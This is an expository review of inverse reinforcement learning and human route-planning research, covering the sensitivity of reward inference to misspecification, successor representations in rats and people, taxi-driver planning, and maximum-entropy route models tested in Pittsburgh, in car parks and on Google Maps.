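In these results, any difference in the ranking counts as a failure, however slight. The sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the size of the error on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the modeller has the discount factor or the dynamics wrong by any amount, the error in the inferred reward can be about 0.5. This holds for softmax, maximum causal entropy and optimal choice. It matters in practice because published estimates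 of how fast people discount the future vary a good deal. The paper leaves open whether hyperbolic discounting leads to a similar result.

The paper also proves that a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. This need not make forecasts much worse. A walker who prefers the café by 0.01 chooses it 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers the doughnuts by 0.01 chooses the café 49.75% of the time. The two could not be distinguished from any realistic log, yet their rewards are opposites on the scale, which does not measure how strong a preference is. A forecaster who confuses them will be wrong by only half a percentage point, unless something magnifies the difference, such as the walker becoming far more careful. The errors from a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics are more serious, though they too are worst cases.

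### One behaviour, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent's planner and reward can't both be inferred from its behaviour, even with a preference for simple explanations. If they are right, a modeller who doubts the assumed planner can't fix the problem just by inferring the planner from the data along with the reward. They define a planner as any function that takes a reward and returns a policy. For any reward and any policy, some planner maps that reward to that policy, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward.

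Most of these pairs look absurd. One pairs a reward of zero for everything with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs what the walker does. In another, the planner takes the largest immediate reward at each corner, and the reward is 1 for each turn she actually makes and 0 for any other. A third puts a minus sign in front of both parts of a sensible pair, so that she hates the café and plans to get as much of what she hates as possible.

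A preference for simplicity does not eliminate such pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate her policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The two pairs built directly from her policy need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are among the simplest that fit. The pair with the minus signs is about as simple as the sensible pair it came from.

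They argue that the sensible pair is probably longer than the simplest ones because it has to specify exactly how and when she is irrational. One example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would have to include the size of that difference. The claim that the sensible pair is longer is a conjecture with informal support, and the other steps of the argument assume a programming language in which operations like adding a minus sign are short. They conclude that inferring a reward requires assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which no amount of observation can supply.

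The result is much less damaging for prediction. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's entire policy, and note that such an observer can predict the agent perfectly. Two pairs that agree on the whole policy give the same forecast in every situation it covers. The pair with the minus signs would badly mislead somebody choosing a lunch for her, but it gives the same forecasts as the sensible pair even on every new map, because the signs cancel there too.

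But nobody has a person's entire policy, which would have to include her turns in districts she has never visited. Planner-reward pairs that agree on a log from one district can disagree elsewhere. Simplicity does help here, because a list of turns grows with every district, while one planner with one reward can cover them all. The shortest program that reproduces her walks across many districts therefore probably contains a planner in some form. Simplicity helps less when two explanations are about equally short. "Alice gives in to temptation" and "Alice likes the main-street branch" both fit her log, and the modeller needs to observe a lunch in a different layout to decide between them.

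### Learning how the agent plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner anyway in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their simulated agents moved around small grids with good and bad squares. The agents included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, agents that overestimated or underestimated the chance of the most likely outcome, and short-sighted agents that noticed only nearby rewards. A neural network learned to predict an agent's policy from a map and a reward.

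To get around the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. They added one of two other assumptions. One is that the modeller knows the reward in some tasks, and can learn the planner there before inferring rewards elsewhere. The other is that the agent is close to optimal, and training starts from that assumption.

Learning the planner could lead to better inferences about rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was only an approximate planner, and using it in place of an exact one lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, modellers would need something between a fully learned planner and a fixed assumption, making use of biases that psychologists already know about. They were judging the networks of 2019, and better learned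 planners would weaken their conclusion. The assumption that people plan alike in similar environments is harder to improve on, and every forecast in a new setting relies on it. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

Knowing an agent's bias can even make its behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent near a hole, with rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its move reveals nothing about what it wants. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

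A narrower approach is to keep a standard planner and infer only how much planning the agent does. Softmax choice depends only on how good each option is, regardless of how hard that is to work out. For example, the best route to the café might be eight blocks long in two districts, but straight in one and through a maze of alleys in the other. A softmax planner that chooses between whole trips gives the same forecast for both districts. A walker who can think only a few turns ahead may reach the café in the first district but settle for doughnuts in the second.

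Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer the number of planning steps along with the reward. Planning afresh for every possible number would be slow, so they use methods that improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. For example, a search that looks 20 moves ahead also produces the answers for 1 to 19 moves, so the modeller can score all 20 planning lengths from one search.

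The first test used five simulated agents, which looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted an agent's next move in states that were not used to fit the model.

| Model | Correct next moves |
|---|---|
| No search | 5% |
| Search always 20 moves deep | 16% |
| Softmax with inferred β | 20% |
| Inferred planning budget | 44% |

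The inferred budgets almost exactly matched the true ones, whereas the inferred values of β hardly differed between an agent that looked one move ahead and one that looked twenty. Random guessing among four directions would be right about 25% of the time, which suggests that the weaker models often predicted the wrong direction. But Jacob and colleagues generated the data with the same kind of planner that their model assumes, so the test shows how the models compare when one assumes the right kind of planner and the others don't.

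The same study also used data from people, who described colours to a partner or played chess. Across all three tasks, including the mazes, inferring a budget predicted behaviour at least as well as softmax, and the inferred budgets rose and fell with measures of the players' skill. The chess result somewhat resembles a forecast in a new setting, because after the opening most games reach positions that neither player has seen before, though the rules and the goal stay the same.

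## Do people and animals re-plan when routes change?

Planning even one move ahead requires some kind of map, but an agent on familiar streets may not need one. Someone who has walked to the same café for three months can get there by repeating the turns that worked, or by remembering roughly where each street tends to lead. A log of her walks would look the same as a planner's until a street closed.

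### Three rats and a barrier

A model-free learner keeps one number for each action in each place, its estimate of the reward that will follow, and adjusts that number a little after every trip. It has no record of how places connect. A model-based learner keeps a map and computes a route when it needs one, as the planners described so far do. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, lies between the two. For each place s, the learner stores how often it can expect to visit every other place s′ afterwards, with later visits counting for less:

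M(s,s′) = E[Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′)],  V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) R(s′).

Here E is an average over possible trips from s, the first sum runs over the steps t, and 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the learner is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that this only rearranges the usual calculation of value, adding up the expected visits first and the rewards afterwards. But the stored visits reflect the routes the learner took on the old map, so they can go out of date.

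Suppose a rat starts at a junction of three corridors, with one-way doors that keep it moving forwards. The middle corridor reaches cheese in three steps. The left corridor takes four steps and joins the middle one just before the cheese. The right corridor takes six steps and reaches the cheese through a separate entrance. The cheese is worth 10, γ is 0.9, and the rat makes no random errors. After long training in all three corridors, the rat takes the middle corridor, whichever kind of learner it is.

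The experimenter now blocks the last step, which the middle and left corridors share. She sets the rat down just inside the middle corridor a few times, until it learns that this corridor no longer leads to the cheese. Then she returns it to the junction.

| Turn | Value before the barrier | Model-free, after | Successor representation, after | Model-based, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
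| Left | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0 |
| Right | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| The rat goes | middle | middle | left | right |

The model-free rat has lowered its values inside the middle corridor, but it hasn't chosen between corridors since the barrier went up, so its value for that turn hasn't changed. The successor rat compares its stored predictions for the first square of each corridor. It has revised the one for the middle, but it still expects the left corridor to end in cheese because it hasn't been there lately. Only the model-based rat works out that the barrier cuts off both. (Some versions of the successor representation attach the prediction to the turn itself, and such a rat would go down the middle too.)

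If there is no barrier, but the experimenter sets the rat down on the last square of the right corridor, it finds new food worth 20 there. The successor rat's stored predictions already include passing that square whenever it turns right, so the value of turning right rises from 5.9 to 19.0 and the rat goes right at once, as the model-based rat does. The model-free rat still goes down the middle. A forecaster who mistakes a successor rat for a planner will predict its choice correctly when the food moves, but will be wrong when the walls move, at least until the rat has walked the altered corridors.

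### Learning that a path now leads elsewhere

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues looked for this pattern in people. In their first experiment, 58 participants watched short sequences of pictures that ended in rewards. Suppose, with illustrative payments, that picture 1 leads to picture 3 and then to picture 5, which pays 10, while picture 2 leads to picture 4 and then to picture 6, which pays 1. Once participants had learned the sequences, the experimenters showed them only the later pictures, with one change. In some games they swapped the payments, so that picture 5 paid 1 and picture 6 paid 10. In others they swapped the links, so that picture 3 led to picture 6 and picture 4 led to picture 5.

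Either change makes picture 2 the better place to start. Participants then rated the two starting pictures, which they had not seen since the change. A model-free learner would not change its preference in either case, and a planner would change it equally in both. A learner with a successor representation would change its preference only when the payments change, because its prediction that picture 1 leads to picture 5 is still true then but is out of date when the routes change.

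Each person played eight games of each kind and four in which nothing changed. People adjusted to both changes, but more to new payments than to new links. Dividing the published t-statistics by the square root of the sample size gives a rough common scale. The adjustment to new links was about 1.2 standard deviations greater than in the unchanged games, and about 0.4 smaller than the adjustment to new payments. People also took longer to answer after the links had changed, perhaps because they were working out the new route then.

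In the second experiment, online participants chose their own moves as they steered a figure through the rooms of a castle. Momennejad and colleagues analysed the 88 of 115 participants who had learned the task. After the change, each made a single choice from the first room. The odds of switching to the newly better option were about 2.2 times as high when the rewards had changed as when the available moves had changed.

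To test whether people find new connections harder to learn than new rewards, the experiment included games where a large reward appeared in a room that participants used to pass over. This changed the best move from the second room, and therefore the best first move. Participants had to learn only about a reward, yet they switched about as rarely as when the available moves had changed. A stored prediction explains this, because it would still be based on the participant's old move from the second room.

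Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a successor representation with planning. Their combined model fit the first experiment closely, but this is weak evidence because the model had two adjustable numbers and, apart from the games without a change, only two averages to match. The unequal adjustment is stronger evidence, because neither a pure planner nor a mixture of planning and model-free learning would produce it.

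A forecaster using a rational planner would have predicted the direction of these adjustments correctly but would have expected people to respond as fully to new connections as to new rewards. The experimenters prevented participants from going through the whole sequence again before the test. A commuter would travel the whole route again the next morning, so the weaker response to new connections mainly affects forecasts of the first trip or two.

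### Gaps in the floor

De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) tested rats and people on the same sequence of maze layouts in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*. Nine rats ran on a square floor of 100 removable tiles, and 18 people explored a virtual copy through a headset, with fog hiding all but the neighbouring tiles. Both groups first learned to find a hidden goal on the complete floor. The experimenters then removed tiles to create impassable gaps. Each of the 25 layouts had ten trials, all with different starting places and a limit of 45 seconds to reach the goal.

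De Cothi and colleagues compared each recorded path with three simulated learners. In one analysis, they moved the learners along the path and calculated the probability of each next step under each learner. The successor representation fitted best on 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials, and the model-free learner fitted worst overall.

In another analysis, which was closer to a real forecast, the researchers trained the learners on the paths that one person or rat had taken through all the earlier layouts, then ran them 100 times on the next one. The learners' settings were fitted to all of that individual's data, so the test was not completely blind. Across all ten trials of a layout, the successor learner's paths were closest to those of both species, but on the first five trials, people's paths were closer to the planner's.

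The planner also reached the goal more often than people did in those first five trials, and more often than rats did throughout. Predictions based on it would therefore have been fairly accurate about how people try to get round a new obstacle, but would have overestimated how often they arrive in time.

The simulated learners also did well when a layout's best routes agreed with those of the previous layout, and struggled when they conflicted. People's difficulties across layouts matched the successor learner's better than the planner's, while rats' difficulties matched both about equally well. A forecaster should therefore ask what the agent last got used to, even if a rational planner with an up-to-date map wouldn't need that information.

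The shift in people's behaviour over the ten trials has two possible causes. Planning takes effort, and de Cothi and colleagues suggest that people may switch to stored predictions once these work well enough. But the starting positions also became harder with each trial and required longer detours, so we can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of difficulty.

The planner in this comparison also kept an old gap on its map until it stood next to that tile, even though the floor changed every ten trials. A person who had noticed the changes would trust an old map less, so a planner that allowed for these changes might have fitted people better. The poor fit for rats doesn't prove that rats don't plan, either. The models assumed that a rat wants the shortest route, but de Cothi and colleagues note that it may also want safety from predators and somewhere to groom. The rats spent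 more time along the edges of the maze than people did, which a planner with a different reward might have predicted.

### Walkers who head towards the goal

The shortest route may be the wrong starting point for forecasting how people walk through a real city. In *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used phone traces from 14,380 pedestrians in Boston and San Francisco. They excluded straight walks, very short walks and any more than 80% longer than the shortest route, leaving about 355,000 walks with an average length of about 860 metres. People consistently walked farther than necessary. The extra distance, as a proportion of the shortest route, grew with the length of the trip up to about a kilometre, then levelled off.

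People sometimes choose different routes between two places depending on which way they are walking. Bongiorno and colleagues compared the two directions for pairs of places that one person had walked between many times. Routes differed by direction at the 5% significance level for 32% of the pairs in Boston and 24% in San Francisco. Chance alone would produce about 5%. These pairs came from only 174 people, but a broader test that pooled different walkers also found the asymmetry. This is evidence against the explanation that walkers want the shortest route but misjudge the length of streets at random. Such walkers should choose the same mix of routes in both directions, since a street is as long one way as the other, and so should a softmax planner that chose between whole routes by length.

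They proposed that people prefer streets that point towards the destination. In their model, the cost of a route is

Σ |θᵢ| lᵢ,

where lᵢ is the length of street segment i and θᵢ is the angle, in radians, between that street and a straight line to the destination. Random errors then disturb each segment's cost. Suppose the café is 400 metres east and 300 metres north of the office, and a walker can take the two legs in either order. Treating each leg as one segment, going east first costs 400 × 0.64 ≈ 257, and going north first costs 300 × 0.93 ≈ 278. The second leg points straight at the café and costs nothing. She should therefore tend to go east first. On the way back, the longer leg runs west, so she should tend to take that one first and come home by different streets.

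For places 150 metres apart, this model gave 68% of the recorded walks a higher probability than the distance model did. The share fell to 53% for places a kilometre apart, perhaps because people take more trouble to save distance on a long walk. The distance model also needed a lot of noise to fit the walks. Its error parameter was 1.06 in Boston, which means that walkers would misjudge the length of about one street in three by more than a factor of 2.9. Errors this large are a typical symptom of misspecification and suggest that the noise is compensating for something missing from the model.

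Bongiorno and colleagues fitted the noise separately in each city, so they found the same pattern in both but didn't use one city's walkers to predict the other's. The direction model's error parameter was 0.44 in Boston and 0.42 in San Francisco, so the Boston value would probably have worked in San Francisco. Confirming that would require a transfer test like those researchers have run on vehicle traces. Bongiorno and colleagues didn't know which walkers were residents, and their data don't show how anyone responded to a closed street.

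For the restaurant owner, the main consequence is that a shortest-path planner may put the walker on the wrong side of a block. In one example from the study, two routes are 935 and 938 metres long, but their direction costs are 516 and 400. If a closure left the walker with those two detours, a distance model would predict a nearly even choice, while the direction model would predict that she is more likely to take the slightly longer one. This difference matters much more for predicting who will pass a shop window than for predicting where she will eat.

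### Taxi drivers and 26,000 streets

London taxi drivers can't plan by comparing every possible route, even though they spend years memorising the city's streets and so should resemble a planner with a complete map. Just two options at each of 30 junctions give more than a billion routes.

Griesbauer, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *London taxi drivers exploit neighbourhood boundaries for hierarchical route planning*, asked 43 licensed drivers, with about 20 years' experience on average, to name every street on routes between given places. The drivers took an average of 1.8 seconds per street. They slowed down at turns, and the division of London into districts also affected their timing, but distance through the street network had little effect. If they had been searching through possible routes as they spoke, they should have taken longer when more streets lay ahead. Griesbauer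 and colleagues conclude that drivers plan across districts first and then fill in the streets within them.

*Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning* (Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer and Brunec, 2025) found that drivers make some decisions early in planning, well before they reach those streets in the route, and that the complexity of the path predicted which decisions came early. According to the University of York (2025), drivers settle the most challenging areas first and work out the rest of the route around them. Drivers can also start with the direction of the destination. In *The dynamic nature of cognition during wayfinding*, a driver asked to go to Guy's Hospital reported knowing immediately that it was to the south-east, behind him.

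These timings show how drivers find a route, but a forecaster mainly needs to know which route they find. Drivers are trained to name the shortest one, so an ordinary shortest-path planner may predict an expert's route well even though it searches differently. Its prediction could be wrong when a small street closes, because a driver who plans by district might take a local detour and miss a better route through another district that an exhaustive search would find. Griesbauer and colleagues didn't test this, because they told drivers to ignore congestion and temporary obstructions.

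A forecaster also shouldn't assume that experts in one city will learn another quickly. According to *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, earlier tests found that taxi drivers remembered less of a complex drawing than other people did, and took longer to learn where 16 objects lay on a table. These tests are weak evidence about learning streets, but they are a reason not to model a London taxi driver as having an accurate mental map of Manchester on the first day there.

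### Old streets that change and new streets

In a district she has never visited, the walker has neither model-free values nor stored predictions, because both are tied to particular places. She has to plan, follow signs or set off in a likely direction. Predicting her route after her office moves across town is therefore a different problem from predicting it after a street closes near the old one. After a closure, she knows most of the map but may act on an outdated summary of it, whereas after a move she has no outdated summary but doesn't know the map. In that respect, a rational planner models her better after a move than after a closure, provided the modeller also limits the planner's knowledge to what a newcomer would know.

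People differ in how well they plan even when they have a complete map. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes a 2025 experiment in which people had to connect all the gems on a grid without passing through any point twice. Their success depended on the size of the map and on how many moves ahead the problem required them to think, which ranged from one to eight. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (2026) tracked where people looked on a map before setting off. The best performers looked early at places that would reveal where all the goals were, while the worst looked more at the first fork. A planning model that assigns value to information should therefore predict the best performers more accurately than the worst.

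Age may matter too. *Separable cognitive and motor decline tracked across adult life-span for goal-directed navigation* (2025) models players of a navigation game as switching between heading efficiently for the next goal and a default of moving where they can see furthest. It uses this model to measure how goal-directedness declines with age. An older newcomer might therefore follow the open avenue when a planning model would predict that she takes the alley.

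For a resident, the most useful records come from days when a route was blocked, because only then do the three kinds of learner behave differently. Suppose a modeller gives the planner a probability of 0.5, the successor representation 0.3 and the model-free learner 0.2, and assumes that each follows its rule 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two corridors at random. The modeller would then forecast a 31% chance that a rat's first choice after the barrier is to go left. If the same rat went left the last time an experimenter trained it and blocked the shared step in this way, the forecast rises to 80%. The walker's log may include a similar morning when roadworks closed her usual street and she either walked up to the fence or turned off two corners earlier.

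## How well do fitted models predict routes on unfamiliar streets?

In a district where a walker has no habits, a modeller has to predict her route from what the streets are like. Researchers have tested such predictions mainly on drivers, since taxis and phones record their routes in bulk. In most tests, the modeller fits the reward to some trips and predicts others over the same streets. A few tests withhold destinations or roads from the fitting data. Only a test that withholds a whole place, such as another city, shows how well a model predicts routes in a new setting.

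### Matching the totals of road features

Much of this work builds on a method from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, here totalled over a whole route, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. If f(ζ) lists the feature totals of route ζ, and θ lists the weights, then

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

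where Z(θ) adds up exp(θ·f) over every route from the origin to the destination. This is softmax choice between whole routes, with β absorbed into the weights. Many ways of spreading probability over the routes would give the same average feature totals as the recorded trips. This one has the highest entropy of them all, which means that it spreads the probability as evenly as those totals allow. It therefore adds no preference for one route over another beyond what the features imply.

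To fit the weights, the modeller climbs the gradient of the log-likelihood,

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

where f̃ is the average of the recorded feature totals and the sum is the average that the model expects. If the model expects more left turns than drivers made, the modeller lowers the weight on left turns, and repeats this until the two averages match.

Suppose drivers can get from a station to a stadium by the main road, which takes 12 minutes and has one turn, or by back streets, which take 10 minutes and have five turns. They choose the main road on eight trips out of ten, so they make 1.8 turns per trip on average. One pair of routes can't determine the weights on both minutes and turns, so the modeller fixes the weight on each minute at −0.5 and fits the weight on each turn.

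| Weight per turn | Reward, main road | Reward, back streets | Probability of main road | Expected turns | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | −5.0 | 0.27 | 3.92 | −2.12 |
| −0.3 | −6.3 | −6.5 | 0.55 | 2.80 | −1.00 |
| −0.6 | −6.6 | −8.0 | 0.80 | 1.79 | 0.01 |

At −0.6, a turn lowers the reward as much as 1.2 extra minutes. In another district, the main road takes 15 minutes with two turns, and the back streets take 11 minutes with four. The two routes have rewards of −8.7 and −7.9, so the model predicts that 31% of drivers will take the main road, compared with the 80% who did in the old district.

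### The same model in transport research

Transport researchers reached nearly the same model from a different direction. In 2013 Fosgerau and colleagues proposed recursive logit, which belongs to the family of choice models that planners also use to forecast demand for a new railway. A traveller at each junction compares the streets ahead, and each street's value includes a random amount that the modeller can't see. The expected value of being at junction s is then

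V(s) = μ log Σ exp((r(s,a) + V(s′)) / μ),

where the sum runs over the streets a leading out of s, s′ is where each one ends, V is zero at the destination, and μ sets the amount of randomness. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, explain that multiplying the resulting choice probabilities along a route gives the maximum-entropy formula exactly. This requires that turns have certain outcomes, that rewards add up along the route without discounting, and that the trip ends at the destination. The two traditions solve the equation differently. According to Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, recursive logit solves a system of linear equations. This is faster on large networks than repeated sweeps, but generally doesn't work with nonlinear rewards.

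The softmax planner described earlier differs slightly from maximum entropy because it values a corner at the average of what the agent will get from there. Suppose three routes to the stadium are equally good, and two of them share their first street. The softmax planner gives each first street a probability of one half, so the two routes that share a street get 25% each and the third gets 50%, whereas maximum entropy gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues regard the uneven split as a fault, partly because the same routes can get different probabilities on the way back. The pedestrians in Boston and San Francisco did often return by different streets, though apparently not because of where the streets forked.

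An even split can also be wrong. If two of the three routes share a street and differ only in which side of a traffic island they pass, most drivers would count them as one way to go. A map that shows the island as a fork will raise the forecast for that way from 50% to 67%. This error can arise when a model fitted in one city is run on another city's map, since the maps may differ in detail. Transport researchers have several corrections for overlapping routes, including a nested recursive logit that lets the randomness vary from street to street.

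A fitted reward can also fail when the street network is denser, because the sum in Z(θ) includes routes that go round in circles. If every corner offers two onward streets and each block subtracts 0.9 from the reward, one more block doubles the number of routes and multiplies the weight of each by e^−0.9, or about 0.41. The total weight is therefore multiplied by 0.81 with each extra block, and the sum converges. In a large district with three onward streets at every corner, the factor is 1.22, so the sum grows without limit and all the probability goes to endless loops. A reward that worked well in the first district then gives no usable forecast in the second. Ziebart and colleagues avoided most such loops by considering only reasonably good routes.

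### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers, tracked over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network around Pittsburgh had over 300,000 segments. They described each route by 22 totals, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. They discarded about 30% of roughly 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They then fitted the weights to a fifth of the rest and predicted the routes of the other 7,403, given where each trip began and ended.

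| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning is designed to find weights that score the recorded routes above all others by a clear margin. The fastest route, which can be found without data on drivers' choices, shared 72% of the distance with the recorded routes, so learning the drivers' preferences added about six percentage points.

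This test held out trips, but the drivers and streets were the same in the training and test sets. Ziebart and colleagues said the method could generalise to road networks it had never encountered, but they didn't test this. A model with 22 weights can't memorise 300,000 road segments, so it would probably have done about as well on Pittsburgh streets missing from the training trips. That argument doesn't extend to another city, where drivers may weigh the same features differently.

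### Pedestrians in a second car park

In *Activity Forecasting* (2012), Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on a scene left out of the fitting data. They used 92 surveillance videos of people walking to a car, leaving one or passing through, with 56 from one scene and 36 from another. A program labelled each patch of ground with categories such as grass, pavement, car and building, and the reward was a weighted sum of these labels and of distances to the labelled objects. The fitted reward, for instance, favoured following the pavement over cutting diagonally across the parking area.

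In the scenes used to fit it, and given the start and destination, the model assigned a typical step of a real path a probability of about 0.20. A model that used only the neighbouring patches gave 0.14. A model based on counts of which way people had moved at each spot gave 0.12, barely better than the 0.11 of a random walk, because it had too few examples for most spots.

They then used the weights fitted to each scene to simulate paths in the other. Errors are average distances between the real and the simulated paths, in pixels on a plan of the ground.

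| Fitted in | Error in scene A | Error in scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Scene A | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| Scene B | 10.4 | 9.0 |

In scene A, weights learned in scene B performed about 6% worse than weights learned in scene A. In scene B, weights learned in scene A performed 17% better than the local ones, which Kitani and colleagues attribute to the larger number of training paths from scene A. A larger dataset from another scene can therefore be more useful than a smaller one from the scene being predicted. But the test covered only one pair of similar scenes, and Kitani and colleagues did not report how well the rival models transferred.

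The test also shows why the description of the ground matters. *Transferable Pedestrian Motion Prediction Models at Intersections* (2018) points out that a model based on walkers' velocities will predict much the same path at a new intersection as at the old one. A model based on pavements and kerbs can adjust its predicted path to fit the new corner.

### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023) ran the largest published test, in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They fitted rewards to 110 million trips on a worldwide graph of about 200 million road segments. Summing over all routes is slow at this scale, so their method does it only for the first H steps from the recorded path, then assumes that the driver takes the single best route to the destination. The method becomes maximum margin planning when H is zero and maximum entropy when H is unlimited.

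The model with a horizon of ten segments was the most accurate and trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy model. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider many options nearby and approximate beyond that. The evidence for this is slight, since the best limited-horizon model matched 50.3% of car routes exactly, compared with 50.1% for the best maximum-entropy model.

The worldwide model predicted the exact route on 49.6% of car trips, compared with 42.8% when routes were predicted from travel times with hand-tuned penalties, a relative gain of 15.9%. The relative gain was 24.1% for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which were tested only in nine metropolitan areas.

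| Reward | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 45.5% |
| Neural network on road features | 46.3% |
| Neural network plus a separate number for every segment | 50.3% |

Over half of the gain over the hand-tuned model comes from the last row, but a reward learned for one segment doesn't help predict routes on a street that nobody has driven. Some of these rewards don't reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed and drivers used the road. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which offset the error in the map.

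Barnes and colleagues split two weeks of trips by date, so the 15.9% is evidence about future trips on the same roads, not about trips in a new city. They also applied the reward fitted in each region to other regions, and accuracy fell. They took this as a sign that preferences vary by region and as a reason not to fit the model in one small area and use it worldwide.

Zhao and Liang's test comes somewhat closer to a new setting. They fitted a neural network to taxi routes in part of Shanghai, with a reward that could depend on the destination as well as the road. It predicted routes better than standard choice models and other imitation methods, even to destinations absent from the training trips. But a trip to such a destination probably still runs mostly along streets that other taxis used in training. Tran and colleagues also note that success with new destinations doesn't show that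 the reward would hold in another city or under another transport policy.

### From one city to another

Tran and colleagues reviewed work up to August 2026 and found little evidence on whether route models transfer between road networks. The closest results come from related forecasts, and most show a moderate loss of performance. In *Ozone* (2026), a road safety model trained on two cities made predictions for a third. Its F1 score for classifying traffic conflicts (1 is perfect) was 0.83, compared with 0.91 within a city. Its area under the curve for crash risk fell from 0.86 to 0.79. The paper calls the second result a transfer efficiency of 92%, but guessing would score 0.5, so the model lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing.

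*How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) reports smaller losses of accuracy for forecasts of how drivers move around a crash. The model's error rose by 2% to 8% at another site in the same city, Nanjing, and by less than 10% in Chongqing. A standard neural network's error rose more. How drivers pass an obstacle probably varies less between cities than how they choose a route to work, so route predictions may lose more accuracy than these figures suggest.

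Some drops in accuracy have little to do with the location. When *HetroD* (2026) compared two leading motion forecasters across datasets, accuracy fell sharply, most of all when the models were trained on drone footage and then made predictions from car-mounted cameras. The paper attributes this to the change of viewpoint. Results within a single dataset don't reveal such problems. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (2025) notes that trajectory forecasting competitions score models on data from the same source as the training data, and argues that tests on other datasets should count equally.

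Data from the new place usually improve predictions. *DeepUrban* (2026) found that they did for vehicles and pedestrians at four locations. *Graph RAG as Human Choice Model* (2025) tested a language model that used 50 examples from San Francisco to predict how people in Cambridge would travel and for how long, and vice versa. Examples from the other city improved its predictions, but less than local ones did. *GTG* (2025) generates whole journeys for new cities from features such as a street's position in the overall layout. It did better than other methods, but still needed training on the new city's road network.

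Testing a fitted model in a different city changes the people as well as the streets. If a model fitted in Pittsburgh does badly in Shanghai, it may mishandle features of the new streets, or the drivers may have different tastes. The walker keeps the same tastes when her office moves, so a forecast for her should avoid the second problem. To measure the first problem alone, researchers would have to follow the same travellers from one place to another.

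### Why forecasts fail on new streets

A missing road feature can distort the weights on the features that remain. Suppose drivers avoid the back streets near the stadium mostly because they are cobbled. The true weights are −0.25 for each turn and −1.4 for the cobbles. The modeller, who has no data on road surfaces, attributes the whole effect to turns and gets a weight of −0.6 per turn, which fits the old trips perfectly. If the new district's back streets are smooth, only 18% of drivers will take the main road there, not the 31% he predicted. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021), a study of drivers in a large Brazilian city, extends the model's states to allow for unobserved features. A modeller who does this still has to specify what the unobserved features are like in the next city.

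Tran and colleagues give the example of a driver who appears to avoid a toll road. She may dislike paying, or may have to drop a child at school by a certain time. She may not know about the road, or may have no car that day. The road may be congested, or her phone may have lost its signal and failed to record that she used it. A model with a flexible reward can fit any of these as a dislike of the toll road, but they lead to different forecasts once the toll changes or the school term ends.

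Local habits are hard to separate from local conditions. The drop in accuracy between Google's regions may reflect local drivers' preferences, but it may also come from differences in traffic, maps or phone signals. Tran and colleagues recommend models that share information across travellers while letting individuals differ, an approach that suits a modeller with little data.

Congestion is a different sort of problem because each driver's best route depends on what the others do. Suppose a crowd leaves a concert in the new district. The main road always takes 15 minutes. The back streets take 11 minutes on a quiet evening, and the model predicts that 69% of drivers will use them. But the back streets are narrow, so they take 11 + 10x minutes when a share x of the crowd uses them. If 69% did, the trip would take about 18 minutes, and at that travel time the model predicts that only 7% would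 choose them. The modeller has to adjust the share until the travel times and the choices agree, which happens at about 32%. Even with the correct reward, then, the forecast for one driver on a quiet evening is more than twice the share of the crowd that takes the back streets.

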